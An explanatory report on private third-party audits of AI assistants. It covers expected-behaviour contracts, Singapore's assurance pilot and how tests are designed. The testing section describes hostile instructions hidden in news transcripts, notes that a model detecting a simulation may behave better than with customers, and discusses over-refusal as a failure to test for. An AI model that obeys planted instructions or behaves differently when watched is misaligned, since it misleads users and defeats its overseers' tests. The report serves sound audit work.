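# Private third-party audits of how AI assistants behave: what they test, what their evidence supports and what they cannot certify

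## What a private audit of an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is an application that people consult in ordinary language, such as a customer-service chatbot or an internal tool that answers employees' questions about policy. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, generates the replies. The deployer is the organisation that offers the assistant to users, and the vendor is the company that builds or sells it. Sometimes one organisation is both. In a private audit, a client hires an outside firm, the auditor, to hold conversations with the assistant and check its replies against written requirements for how it should behave. The client is usually the deployer, but vendors also commission audits to reassure their customers.

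The auditor examines the whole application, because much can go wrong in an assistant even when the model inside it has not changed.

### The layers of an assistant

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, describes the usual parts of an AI assistant in its guide for testers, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). An assistant has a model and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that fixes the tone and limits of the replies. It often also has a store of documents, from which a retrieval step fetches passages for the model to use. Filters screen the user's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. Some assistants also have tools, which are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order.

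Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, and a customer asks to return headphones she bought 40 days ago. The right answer is no. The model can get this wrong on its own, since language models sometimes generate false statements even when the correct rule is in their input. Other parts of the assistant can also cause errors while the model stays the same. If a manager adds an instruction to find a solution for every customer, the replies may begin to offer refunds. If nobody deletes last Christmas's policy, which allowed 60 days, the retrieval step may fetch that page. The order tool may return the delivery date instead of the purchase date, so that the count comes out at 25 days. If an engineer tries to prevent these errors by blocking any reply that offers a refund, the output filter will also cause a customer who is entitled to a refund on day ten to be refused.

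A high rank on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a deployed application. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that the model may still fail once a deployer adds its own data, filters and retrieval. Correct answers can also hide faults, as in IMDA's example of an application that replies correctly although its retrieval step fetched irrelevant documents. IMDA recommends both output testing, which judges only the final reply, and component testing, which examines the parts.

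### First, second and third parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary for testing and certification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, classifies tests by who performs them. A first party is the provider of the product, such as a vendor that tests its own chatbot. A second party has a user's interest in the product, such as a shop that tries out the chatbot before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

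Hiring an outside firm does not alone make either test a third-party one. ISO/IEC counts a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control as a first party, and a consultant whom the purchaser controls as a second party. Whether a test is third-party therefore depends largely on whether the client can dictate the questions, the scoring or the wording of the findings. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority and does not mention money, so a paid auditor can qualify.

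Writers on AI policy mostly classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the developer, but they disagree on the names. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines an audit by a firm under contract to the developer as a second-party audit, and counts only organisations with no such contract as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the contracted firm an "external" auditor, while *AI auditing* (2024) calls it "internal". In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report a convention under which third parties include outsiders engaged specifically to conduct the audit, and add that some people would not accept a paid consultant as external oversight. They advise looking at the institutional arrangements rather than relying on the labels, which seems right given how inconsistently the labels are used.

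Commercial use of the term "third-party" is loose. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, refers to the firms that test deployers' applications as third-party testers. A buyer who reads "third-party tested" on a product page can safely assume only that another company ran the tests, and should ask for any other details.

### Benchmarks, red teams, exposés and certificates

An audit needs requirements set before testing starts. ISO/IEC includes this in its definition, and Raji and colleagues similarly describe audits as evaluations of performance against expected behaviour. The shop's auditor would have to get the 30-day rule in writing first, and could then find that the assistant broke it in, say, four conversations out of 300.

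A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with reference answers or marking criteria, that testers can give to many systems. IMDA considers a good benchmark useful for testing anticipated risks and comparing similar applications, if it resembles the situation the application will face. No public benchmark, for example, contains a particular shop's returns policy. In red teaming, a tester searches for failures and adapts each attempt to the last reply, sometimes over a long conversation. IMDA's use of the term covers harmless but confusing questions as well as hostile ones. Red teaming typically produces a list of failures, and the length of the list depends heavily on how hard and how cleverly people searched. Many auditors use both methods in an audit.

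Outsiders also test assistants without asking permission. The Markup, an American news outlet, tested a chatbot that New York City had announced for business owners in October 2023. Its *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the bot gave unlawful answers, such as that bosses could take workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate by source of income. Days later the tool was still on the city's website, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Almost two years later, a new mayor announced its end, saying that scrapping the "unusable" bot would help to close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which 22 public broadcasters working with the European Broadcasting Union asked four well-known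 assistants questions about the news and found that they routinely misrepresented it.

These outsiders choose their own targets and publish what they like. But according to *AI auditing*, auditors without a contract typically struggle to get the information they need and are open to retaliation from the company. Some writers don't call such work an audit. The assurance audits proposed in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require formal access to the system, which journalists rarely have. Still, anyone can read the New York chatbot's answers, which is more than the public learns from most commissioned audits.

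Certification comes after testing. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's attestation, based on a review and a decision, that the object fulfils specified requirements. An audit can be sound even if it finds many breaches, but a third party issues a certificate only if it decides that the object meets the requirements. ISO/IEC notes that even then, the certificate does not of itself provide a legal guarantee.

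### How an engagement runs

Much of the public detail on commissioned audits comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation ran in Singapore in 2025. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the pilot. The order of work below follows the pilot's practice and IMDA's guide, with the shop as the client.

The shop and the auditor first decide which failures matter enough to test. Some pairs in the pilot began with a comprehensive list of AI risks and cut it down, which gives more reassurance where regulators take an interest. Others began with what the deployer and the people affected cared about, which was quicker but could leave them with choices to justify later. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said that running tests and computing numbers is easy, but knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results is hard.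 Deciding what and how to test took up so much of the pilot that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

The firms then agree on two documents. One is an ordinary legal agreement covering the fee and confidentiality. The other is the expected-behaviour contract, a written set of testable statements about what the assistant must, may and must not do, including how much failure is tolerable. IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications and leaves each organisation to set its own. The shop, for example, might tolerate refund offers after day 30 in no more than one conversation in a hundred.

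The auditor then needs access to the assistant. It may get a programming connection to the live assistant, a copy of the system used only for testing (a staging environment), or records of past conversations with personal details removed. Confidentiality, privacy or security constraints hindered five of the pilot's 17 cases, and across the pilot such constraints affected access to test data, system prompts and even the application itself. How much the auditor can explain depends on its access. From the final replies alone, it can establish that the assistant offered a refund on day 40, but not whether the cause was a stale document or a wrong date.

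The auditor next sends its questions, and a judge, which may be a simple rule, a person or a second language model, decides whether each reply breaks a requirement. The shop or its vendor then repairs what failed, and the auditor tests again. A retest that repeats only the failed questions would miss that the engineer's overactive filter stops the false refunds by refusing the valid ones too. In the pilot, many teams needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, counting both deployer and tester, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

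The client pays for the report and receives it. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the client also decides what to do with it, and a shop's customers will probably not see it, even in redacted form. Raji and colleagues point out that companies in other fields have used non-disclosure agreements to keep unwelcome findings private. For developers of the most powerful AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full report, and that the public see a redacted one.

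The deployer decides whether to launch the assistant; the auditor supplies evidence but has no veto. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a scheme for recognising competent testing firms, leaves procuring organisations responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The client also selects the auditor, agrees the requirements, sets the pass mark, controls the report and decides how to act on it.

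### The Singapore pilot and its successor

The pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany. AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules. The application had to use at least one language model or a model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or being prepared for launch, not an experiment. The work had to be technical testing, not a review of paperwork and procedures. The tests had to cover the application and not just the underlying model. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

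Five of the 17 deployers were vendors whose applications were meant for use by their own business clients. Nine of the applications were already in full production when audited, seven were in a trial version or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders.

Deployers named the risks that mattered most to them, and the pairs tested a selection in the time available. Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers, was the most common risk, with 15 use cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case had nine each, reputational damage and unfair bias had five each, and security and improper disclosure of data had three each. Accuracy came first because most of these applications summarised documents or answered questions from them.

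Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks. Testers simulated unusual situations in ten, wrote or collected data for the particular application in nine, and red-teamed in seven. Many cases combined methods. Testers used benchmarks for problems that look much the same everywhere, such as toxic content or insecure code, but not to check whether an answer matched the deployer's internal documents. Without a benchmark, someone had to produce the test material, and finding or generating test material was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases.

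From all this the foundation drew four recommendations:

- Test what matters in the particular context, and spend time on deciding what that is.
- Do not expect suitable test data to exist already.
- Look inside the application as well as at its final output.
- Use language models as judges, but design them with care and calibrate them against people.

It added that human experts are needed at every stage, and that organisations underestimate how much of their time this takes.

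The pilot is solid evidence that such audits take place, since it involved named firms testing real applications and produced a published account of how they worked. But it is weak evidence that audits improve assistants. IMDA and the foundation deliberately sought no access to the test results, so nobody can use the pilot to calculate how often the 17 applications failed or how many deployers changed anything afterwards. The participants were also volunteers with an interest in looking careful, and at least some testers may have worked unpaid in the hope of later business.

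The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. An organisation applies, the programme introduces it to testing firms, and the two sides agree commercial terms. They then have up to three months to test and write up a case study for publication. Under the terms in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), IMDA charges nothing for introductions, and results stay between deployer and tester unless one of them asks to share them with a regulator. IMDA was also working towards reimbursing deployers for part of the tester's fee. Participants publish their methods, thresholds and difficulties, but not their scores, and regulators are not expected to certify anything.

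By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation. That total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group contained 13 pairs. The latest applications included a guide to clinical protocols for junior hospital doctors, a legal research tool, and a chatbot offering emotional support to children. New entrants must also add something to what the organisers already know, which favours novel applications.

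Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

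## The expected-behaviour contract

In a private audit, the expected-behaviour contract lists the requirements the assistant is tested against, and each statement in it is called a clause. Two auditors can reach the same result about an assistant only if they test it against the same requirements.

### The four parts of a clause

A clause needs four parts: the inputs it covers (the input class), the behaviour it requires (the expected behaviour), a limit on how often the assistant may fail (the failure budget), and a way to check each reply (the test oracle). *Behavioral Contracts*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, sets out this format and these terms.

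The inputs should be a category with a rule for what belongs in it. "Questions about our products" is too broad for any sample to represent, and a list of twelve questions is too narrow. tianpan.co suggests that it should be possible to tell whether a message belongs in the category without running the assistant. Because an assistant may word the same answer differently each time, the behaviour should be a property that doesn't depend on exact wording, such as "gives the correct price and no contradictory price". The threshold is a business decision, since an assistant that quotes wrong prices 2% of the time is a very different product from one that does so 0.1% of the time. The checking method should be specific enough that two people who apply it separately reach the same verdict.

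The idea comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer proposed "design by contract" in the 1980s. Programmers state what must be true before a piece of software runs, what it guarantees afterwards and what always stays true. For instance, a sorting function guarantees that it will return the same items in order, and a programmer can check this on every run. The approach does not carry over directly to language models, because one question can produce several acceptable replies and occasionally a wrong one.

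Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts Meyer's scheme to AI systems. Song's contract has five parts: the context, including the evidence the assistant needs; the inputs; the set of acceptable outcomes; the procedure for reaching a verdict; and limits on time, cost and tool use. Thresholds go into separate acceptance criteria. A verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure under safety rules but leaves it out of the calculation under quality rules. If the two sides don't settle this in advance, they can later change a result by choosing how to count indeterminate verdicts. The paper is more useful as a guide to writing contracts than as evidence that contracts improve assistants, because its two case studies are a small program with no language model in it and a worked example with invented figures.

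Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, divide requirements into hard ones, where a single violation breaches the contract, and soft ones, where a violation is tolerable if the system corrects it within a set number of turns. They define satisfaction as a probability. For the hard requirements the condition is:

P(no hard requirement is broken on any turn of the session) ≥ p

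Here p is the level the parties have chosen, and the preconditions must hold at the start. The formula covers the whole session. Suppose an assistant keeps to a clause in 99% of its replies and its errors are independent. It will still break the clause at least once in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies. A threshold of "1%" is therefore ambiguous unless the contract states whether it counts replies or conversations.

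### Where clauses come from

Company policy is the obvious source for the contract, but policies written for human staff often leave room for judgement, as in "managers may make exceptions". Someone has to decide how the assistant should handle those exceptions.

An auditor can conveniently turn each fact in the assistant's knowledge base, its own store of documents, into a question with a known answer. But this tests only whether the assistant repeats what is in the documents. If a page is out of date, an answer that matches it will be wrong. Song wants the owners of the information to decide in advance which source takes priority when two disagree, or to require the assistant to stop and report the conflict.

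The law sets some of the expected behaviour, whether or not the company has a policy. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), Britain's consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. Its assistant must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, and must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

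The assistant's system prompt is another possible source, but a poor one on its own. An auditor who copies clauses from it will test whether the assistant obeys its engineers, who may have misread the policy. The clauses will also go out of date whenever someone edits the prompt.

The last source is the model specification, a document in which the developer of the underlying model describes how it should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which deployers and users can't override, from defaults, which they can. A shop can therefore change the assistant's tone but can't authorise it to break a hard rule. A revision in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026),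 and a deployer could easily write its own clause on that subject. But OpenAI stresses that the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product.

### Whether models follow their specifications

The public evidence does not justify skipping a clause because the model's developer has already promised the behaviour. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls that evidence patchy. Some violations are hard to notice, since a user may not realise that a model has manipulated them. Evaluations may miss real patterns of use, such as extremely long chats. Developers also don't always make clear which evaluation, if any, goes with which promised behaviour. Chan's example is the published safety documentation for GPT-5.3 Codex, in which OpenAI discussed avoiding destructive actions on data but did not clearly evaluate whether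 the model pauses for approval when it should.

Chan proposes that developers report, for every behaviour in a specification, either a test result or the reason there is none. Chan also proposes that they publish results from after release, describe serious violations, and explain their procedures, such as whether a particular employee is responsible for adherence. Chan acknowledges that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not mean anything, and that outsiders may be unable to check either figure. Pressure to show good results could also lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve.

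*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own test suite for its specification, and OpenAI acknowledged at the same time that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers with 20 questions for each statement in three published documents. In its main measure, which was deliberately undemanding, a developer's model answered the questions and then judged whether its own answers met the developer's rules. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The Google figure was doubtful even then, because it rests on 2022 rules for a system called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether these still apply to Google's models.

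Chan also raises the possibility of "downstream specs", in which deployers publish how they intend their own assistants to behave. These could be more useful to the public than the model developers' documents. For example, a developer is unlikely to specify how to handle certain legal questions, while a deployer in the legal field has the expertise and the incentive to do so. An expected-behaviour contract would serve well as a downstream spec if the client published it.

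### Kinds of clause

Most contracts will need clauses on what the assistant answers and what it declines to answer. A clause on faithful answers might require an employer's internal assistant to state only leave entitlements that appear in the current staff handbook. A clause on scope might forbid a bank's card-services assistant to recommend shares. The contract also needs a clause on over-refusal, because otherwise an assistant could pass every safety test by sending everyone to a human. For example, the bank's assistant must not turn away a customer who asks why a shop abroad declined her card. Song calls this failure avoidable abstention, meaning that the assistant refused or passed the matter on although it had the evidence and authority to deal with it.

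Handing over to a person is still sometimes the right response. An energy supplier could require its assistant to give the emergency number and offer a transfer in its first reply to anyone who reports a smell of gas. Song distinguishes handing over from withholding an answer for lack of evidence and from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. A contract should make the same distinctions, since a customer who forgot to give an order number should be asked for it rather than transferred.

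The CMA tells businesses to inform customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. A simple clause would require the assistant to say that it is an AI whenever a user asks whether they are talking to a person. A stricter clause would require this statement in the opening message of every conversation.

Privacy clauses cover what the assistant may reveal and to whom. For example, a clinic's booking assistant must not give appointment details to someone who has not passed the identity check. Limits on tool use cover what the assistant may do. An airline's assistant, for instance, must not issue a voucher above £100 without staff approval. To test such a limit properly, an auditor needs the tool's own records as well as the assistant's replies, because the assistant may say it has issued a voucher when it has not, or issue one without mentioning it.

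A consistency clause requires the assistant to make the same decision on the same facts, however the user words the question. A town council might want its parking-permit assistant to treat a resident who writes in slang, or with spelling mistakes, like one who writes formal English. The auditor has to compare replies to different wordings of the same question, so the threshold applies to groups of replies. An assistant can be consistently wrong, so this clause can't replace one on faithful answers.

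### A fictional example: the returns assistant

The example here is again the shop with the 30-day returns rule. The shop, its policy and all the thresholds below are fictional. The shop's managers have asked for an assistant that is "helpful and accurate about refunds". Nobody can score an assistant against that request, so the auditor and the shop replace it with four clauses.

| Inputs covered | Behaviour required | Threshold | Method of checking |
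|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to return unwanted goods more than 30 days after purchase | Never promises a refund the policy does not allow | Broken in at most 1 conversation in 100 | Compare the purchase date with the reply; a person reads doubtful cases |
| Requests to return unwanted goods within 30 days of purchase | Confirms that a refund is available and explains how to claim it | Broken in at most 3 in 100 | A language model judges the reply against the policy; a person checks a sample |
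| General questions about the returns rules, with no particular order | States the 30-day limit, counted from purchase, and adds no condition missing from the policy | Broken in at most 2 in 100 | A language model compares each claim with the policy; a person checks a sample |
| Reports of faulty goods, and orders the assistant cannot find | Offers a transfer to staff and gives no decision on the refund | Broken in at most 2 in 100 | A rule looks for the transfer in the system's log; a person reads replies without one |

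The clauses on late returns and general questions replace the managers' word "accurate", and the clause on valid returns mostly replaces "helpful". An assistant that refused every customer would handle all late returns correctly but fail on valid ones. The clause on transfers covers a less obvious error, in which the order system fails to respond and the assistant may treat the customer as someone who never bought anything. Song warns against treating a missing record as a negative answer in this way.

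The word "never" in the behaviour column gives engineers a target, while the threshold is the failure rate at which the shop would consider the assistant unfit. The threshold resolves an apparent conflict with the International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), which lists "never" among the unachievable absolutes that writers should avoid. A later section covers the statistical question of whether a few hundred test conversations can show that the failure rate is below one in a hundred.

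"Promises" is harder to define than "never". "You'll get your money back" is plainly a promise, while "I can't approve this, but a colleague can tell you whether an exception applies" is plainly not. "Send them back and we'll see what we can do" is less clear, because a customer might pay for postage after reading it. The shop decides to count as a breach any reply that invites a late return without stating that the 30-day limit has passed, and puts all three sentences into the contract as examples. OpenAI similarly chooses examples close to the boundary and marks which replies comply. It considers a rule good if one reader can write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it.

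### Conflicting and vague clauses

Clauses that make sense separately can contradict each other. Suppose a man asks the returns assistant whether his wife can still return a coat she bought last week. The clause on valid returns requires the assistant to say yes, but a privacy clause forbids discussing another person's order. INCOSE requires that the requirements in a set do not conflict, but even carefully written documents contain conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a search for them in published model specifications, using scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles. Models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and high divergence strongly predicted a problem in the specification, such as a direct contradiction.

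An auditor can use the same signal on a small scale. If the assistant or several models handle the same situation in opposite ways, the problem may lie in the clauses that cover it. A contract with 20 clauses has 190 pairs of clauses, few enough to check by hand. An order of priority can resolve conflicts between them, as in the Model Spec, which gives each instruction a level of authority. In the coat example, privacy should take priority, and the assistant can still state the general 30-day rule without opening the coat order.

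Other clauses are too vague to score. INCOSE warns against words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient", which are common in customer-service policies. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes a sensible way to handle vague words when checking software. If no measurable condition can replace a word like "strong" or "instantly", the tool records the requirement as defective instead of turning it into a misleading rule. For assistants, Song has at least two experts independently label a sample of cases, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous rule. If the experts still disagree about "uses a warm tone" after a rewrite, the auditor should list it as untested.

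Precise wording can also lead to wrong verdicts. OpenAI's specification told models to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and only generic advice. When Ahmed and colleagues tested this, the language models acting as judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. The judges applied the clause literally, even though this defeated its purpose. Someone should therefore read a sample of failures before anyone changes the assistant, because the fault may be in the clause.

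### An unlawful policy, and documents that disagree

Suppose the fictional shop is in Britain and its policy adds that sale items are never refundable, for any reason. A customer reports that the headphones he bought in the sale five days ago don't work. Consumers have statutory rights over faulty goods under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and the CMA expects a business to take those rights into account when it sets up an AI agent to handle refunds. If the contract copies the shop's policy, the audit will pass an assistant that misinforms the customer and fail one that states the law correctly, so a perfect score would be evidence that the shop consistently misleads its customers.

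The contract should state that the law overrides company policy, and the shop's lawyers should approve the clauses that depend on the law. An auditor who spots a clause that looks unlawful should raise it with the client and decline to score it if the client won't change it. But testing firms are seldom experts in consumer law, so they will probably miss many unlawful clauses.

Disagreement between a company's own statements has already led to a legal ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the "Bereavement travel" page,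 where the airline stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. The airline pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page, but the tribunal said customers should not have to check one part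 of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the cause of the error is unknown. The chatbot may have accurately repeated an old document, in which case it would have passed an audit against its own documents but failed one against the "Bereavement travel" page. A contract therefore has to name the authoritative document, and the auditor should compare the company's other statements with it before testing. Naming one gives the auditor a standard for scoring replies but probably does not protect the company, since the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the website was accurate.

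### What the client leaves out

The main objection to audits of this kind is that the client approves the clauses, so the tests never cover a subject that the client overlooked or preferred to avoid. Song concedes that, for contracts in general, passing every test does not rule out a failure that the contract omitted. The incentive that Chan describes for developers applies to clients too, because leaving out a difficult clause is cheaper than fixing the assistant.

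Auditors can add baseline clauses that apply to every assistant. IMDA's sandbox lists four risks that these clauses could cover, namely hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It also suggests checking for breaches of industry regulations and for a lack of human oversight or recourse. Participants in the sandbox don't have to test all of this, but IMDA asks them to explain which parts of its guidance they considered irrelevant. Private auditors could likewise require the client to give a written reason for removing a baseline clause. Certification bodies go further by testing against published requirements that the client can't edit.

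Baseline clauses work well against the omission of common risks, but they help much less with facts that only the company knows. If the fictional shop forgets to tell the auditor that it has extended its returns period for Christmas, a baseline clause against invented facts won't help, because the assistant's wrong answers will match every document the auditor has. Baseline clauses also don't determine which customers the test represents. If the shop supplies only questions in fluent English, the auditor may never learn how the assistant treats customers who write in broken English. The client can also accept a baseline clause but insist on a threshold so lax that no assistant would fail it.

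Baseline clauses also miss harms that are invisible in any single conversation. The returns assistant might truthfully and politely mention store credit before refunds every time, and as a result many customers might accept it instead of the refund they are owed. The assistant would still satisfy all four clauses in the table and the baseline list. An auditor would have to suspect a problem first, then compare outcomes across many conversations to catch it.

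Some omissions become apparent only when the assistant is in use. Song recommends checking every live conversation against the contract and grouping those that resemble no known scenario, so that experts can see which clauses are missing. An auditor can do this only after launch, because it requires records of real conversations.

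## How the tests are designed and run

Once the client has approved the contract, the auditor needs messages to test whether the assistant keeps to it. Most audits combine questions drawn from the assistant's own documents, realistic questions that those documents don't cover, and hostile messages meant to make the assistant misbehave. An assistant can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which kind of message it came from.

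### Questions from the assistant's own documents

An auditor can cheaply generate thousands of questions about documents. Software cuts the documents into passages, and for each one a language model writes a question that the passage answers. For the fictional shop with the 30-day returns rule, a passage on refunds might yield "How long do I have to send something back?" The auditor knows which passage each question came from, so it can check the assistant's answer and citation against that passage.

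Questions generated from a passage are probably the easiest the assistant will ever get, because an answer certainly exists and the question tends to share words with the passage, which makes the passage easier to retrieve. Real customers will be harder to serve, so a low score is a serious warning, while a high score is only limited evidence that the assistant will serve them well.

The method works less well in specialised fields. The testing firm Resaro tried it on LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law, and reported the difficulties in *Grounding Legal Research*. Lawyers can phrase one concept in many ways, newer decisions can supersede older ones, and a small change in a question's framing can change the correct answer. If a generated question lacks the context needed to determine a single right answer, the auditor may mark a good reply as wrong.

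### Questions the documents don't cover

Customers don't know what the shop's documents cover, so one may ask whether she can return a gift without a receipt when the policy never mentions gifts. The retrieval step then finds nothing useful, or only a partly relevant passage, and the model may invent a rule. Test questions that the documents don't answer mainly reveal these invented rules, along with refusals of questions the assistant could have handled.

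Auditors collect these questions from outside documents, write them by hand or have language models propose them. They are harder to score than document questions because there may be no passage to compare with the reply. The contract has to state beforehand whether the assistant should answer from general knowledge, admit that it doesn't know or hand the conversation over to a person.

Auditors can also repeat or reword a question that the assistant has already answered. Resaro repeated questions to LawNet AI word for word, and also changed them with typing errors, synonyms, filler words, paraphrases and shifts in tone that kept the meaning. Exact repeats show whether the assistant's answers vary even when the wording stays the same. If the answers vary only after rewording, the assistant is sensitive to how people write.

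### Hostile inputs

Hostile messages are meant to make the assistant override its safeguards, for example to produce harmful content or disclose confidential data. IMDA distinguishes attacks that users type from instructions hidden in material the assistant reads. In testing AGILTrust, a media-analysis tool from the Singaporean engineering group ST Engineering, AIDX Tech placed hostile instructions inside otherwise neutral news transcripts. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*, it did so because someone who wants to distort the analysis need not be a user of the tool.

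A successful attack proves that the assistant has a weakness, but the assistant may not be secure even if a thousand attacks fail, since a more skilful attacker may succeed. The share of attacks that succeed does not measure the share of customers who get a bad reply, because few customers attack the assistant and the auditor chose the attacks.

Some auditors stop at the first failure instead of measuring how often failures occur. Asenion, which tested a recruitment assistant called SAVOS, stopped testing a category of risk as soon as one attack worked and rated that category high-risk. If no attack worked, Asenion continued until it could put the failure rate at 1% or less with 95% confidence, according to AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*. The rule saves money and suits risks where a single failure is unacceptable. But after a failure, the client has little idea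 whether the attack works one time in five or one time in five thousand.

Auditors should run ordinary questions alongside the hostile ones to catch over-refusal.

### Conversations of several turns

Testing single questions misses failures that build up over a conversation, because an assistant's earlier replies become part of the input for its later ones. Auditors therefore simulate whole conversations. Typically a language model plays the customer, with an assigned goal and writing style. The shop's simulated customer might first ask about delivery, then mention that the headphones arrived late, and finally ask for a refund on day 40.

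Simulators differ in whether the customer's next message depends on the assistant's last reply. A fixed script is easy to repeat exactly, but the customer's messages may stop making sense if the assistant gives an unexpected answer. An adaptive simulator stays coherent and can press on a weak reply, but the conversation will vary somewhat from run to run.

An assistant's design may determine where auditors look for failures. The Singaporean company MangaChat has a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people, mainly aged 7 to 17. It moves through four stages: getting to know the user's feelings, asking structured questions, assessing the answers and, where it detects distress, suggesting where to get help. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths*, AIDX Tech tested different risks at different stages and concluded that a single-turn test of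 the whole application misses failures that arise between stages. To test the last stage, AIDX Tech expressed suicidal distress in different ways and compared the chatbot's responses for accuracy and consistency.

Testers can also repeat sessions to check for inconsistent behaviour. Nanyang Technological University's medical school in Singapore trains students with a voice assistant that plays a patient. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering asked it the same 29 clinical questions three times, in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. The patient behaved the same whatever the tone, which is a fault in a tool for teaching empathy. The testers also checked whether the patient changed details of his history, such as when he gave up smoking.

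Running such tests takes engineering work. Testers could reach the relevant feature of SAVOS only by logging in, not through an API, and had difficulty restarting conversations from the same point. The client and Asenion had to write custom code before they could test at scale.

### Checking what the assistant did

When an assistant can cancel orders, issue vouchers or change addresses, the auditor checks the resulting records as well as the replies. It sets up a test account with known contents, such as one pair of headphones bought ten days ago, and a simulated customer asks for a refund. After the conversation, the auditor checks the order system, which should show exactly one refund, for the right amount, and no other change. It then resets the account for the next test.

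Some tasks have several acceptable final states, for instance when the customer may choose between a refund and store credit, and a state check must allow for all of them. A state check also can't detect what the assistant only looked at. If the assistant opened another customer's order before issuing the right refund, the order records will be correct, and only a log of its tool calls will show the breach.

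The test tools should resemble the real ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this among the lessons of an international testing exercise led by Singapore. It says realistic tasks and tools cause fewer tool errors and may make a model less likely to detect that it is in a simulation. A model that detects the simulation might behave better than it would with customers.

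Few published audits describe state checks. The nearest example is Knovel Engineering's 2026 test of Earlybird, an accounting system whose AI agents read invoices and receipts, write entries in a company's ledger and match them with bank transactions. Knovel used about 100 financial documents and compared the system's extracted data, classifications and matches with human-verified records. It also blurred, tilted and compressed some documents to imitate careless phone photographs.

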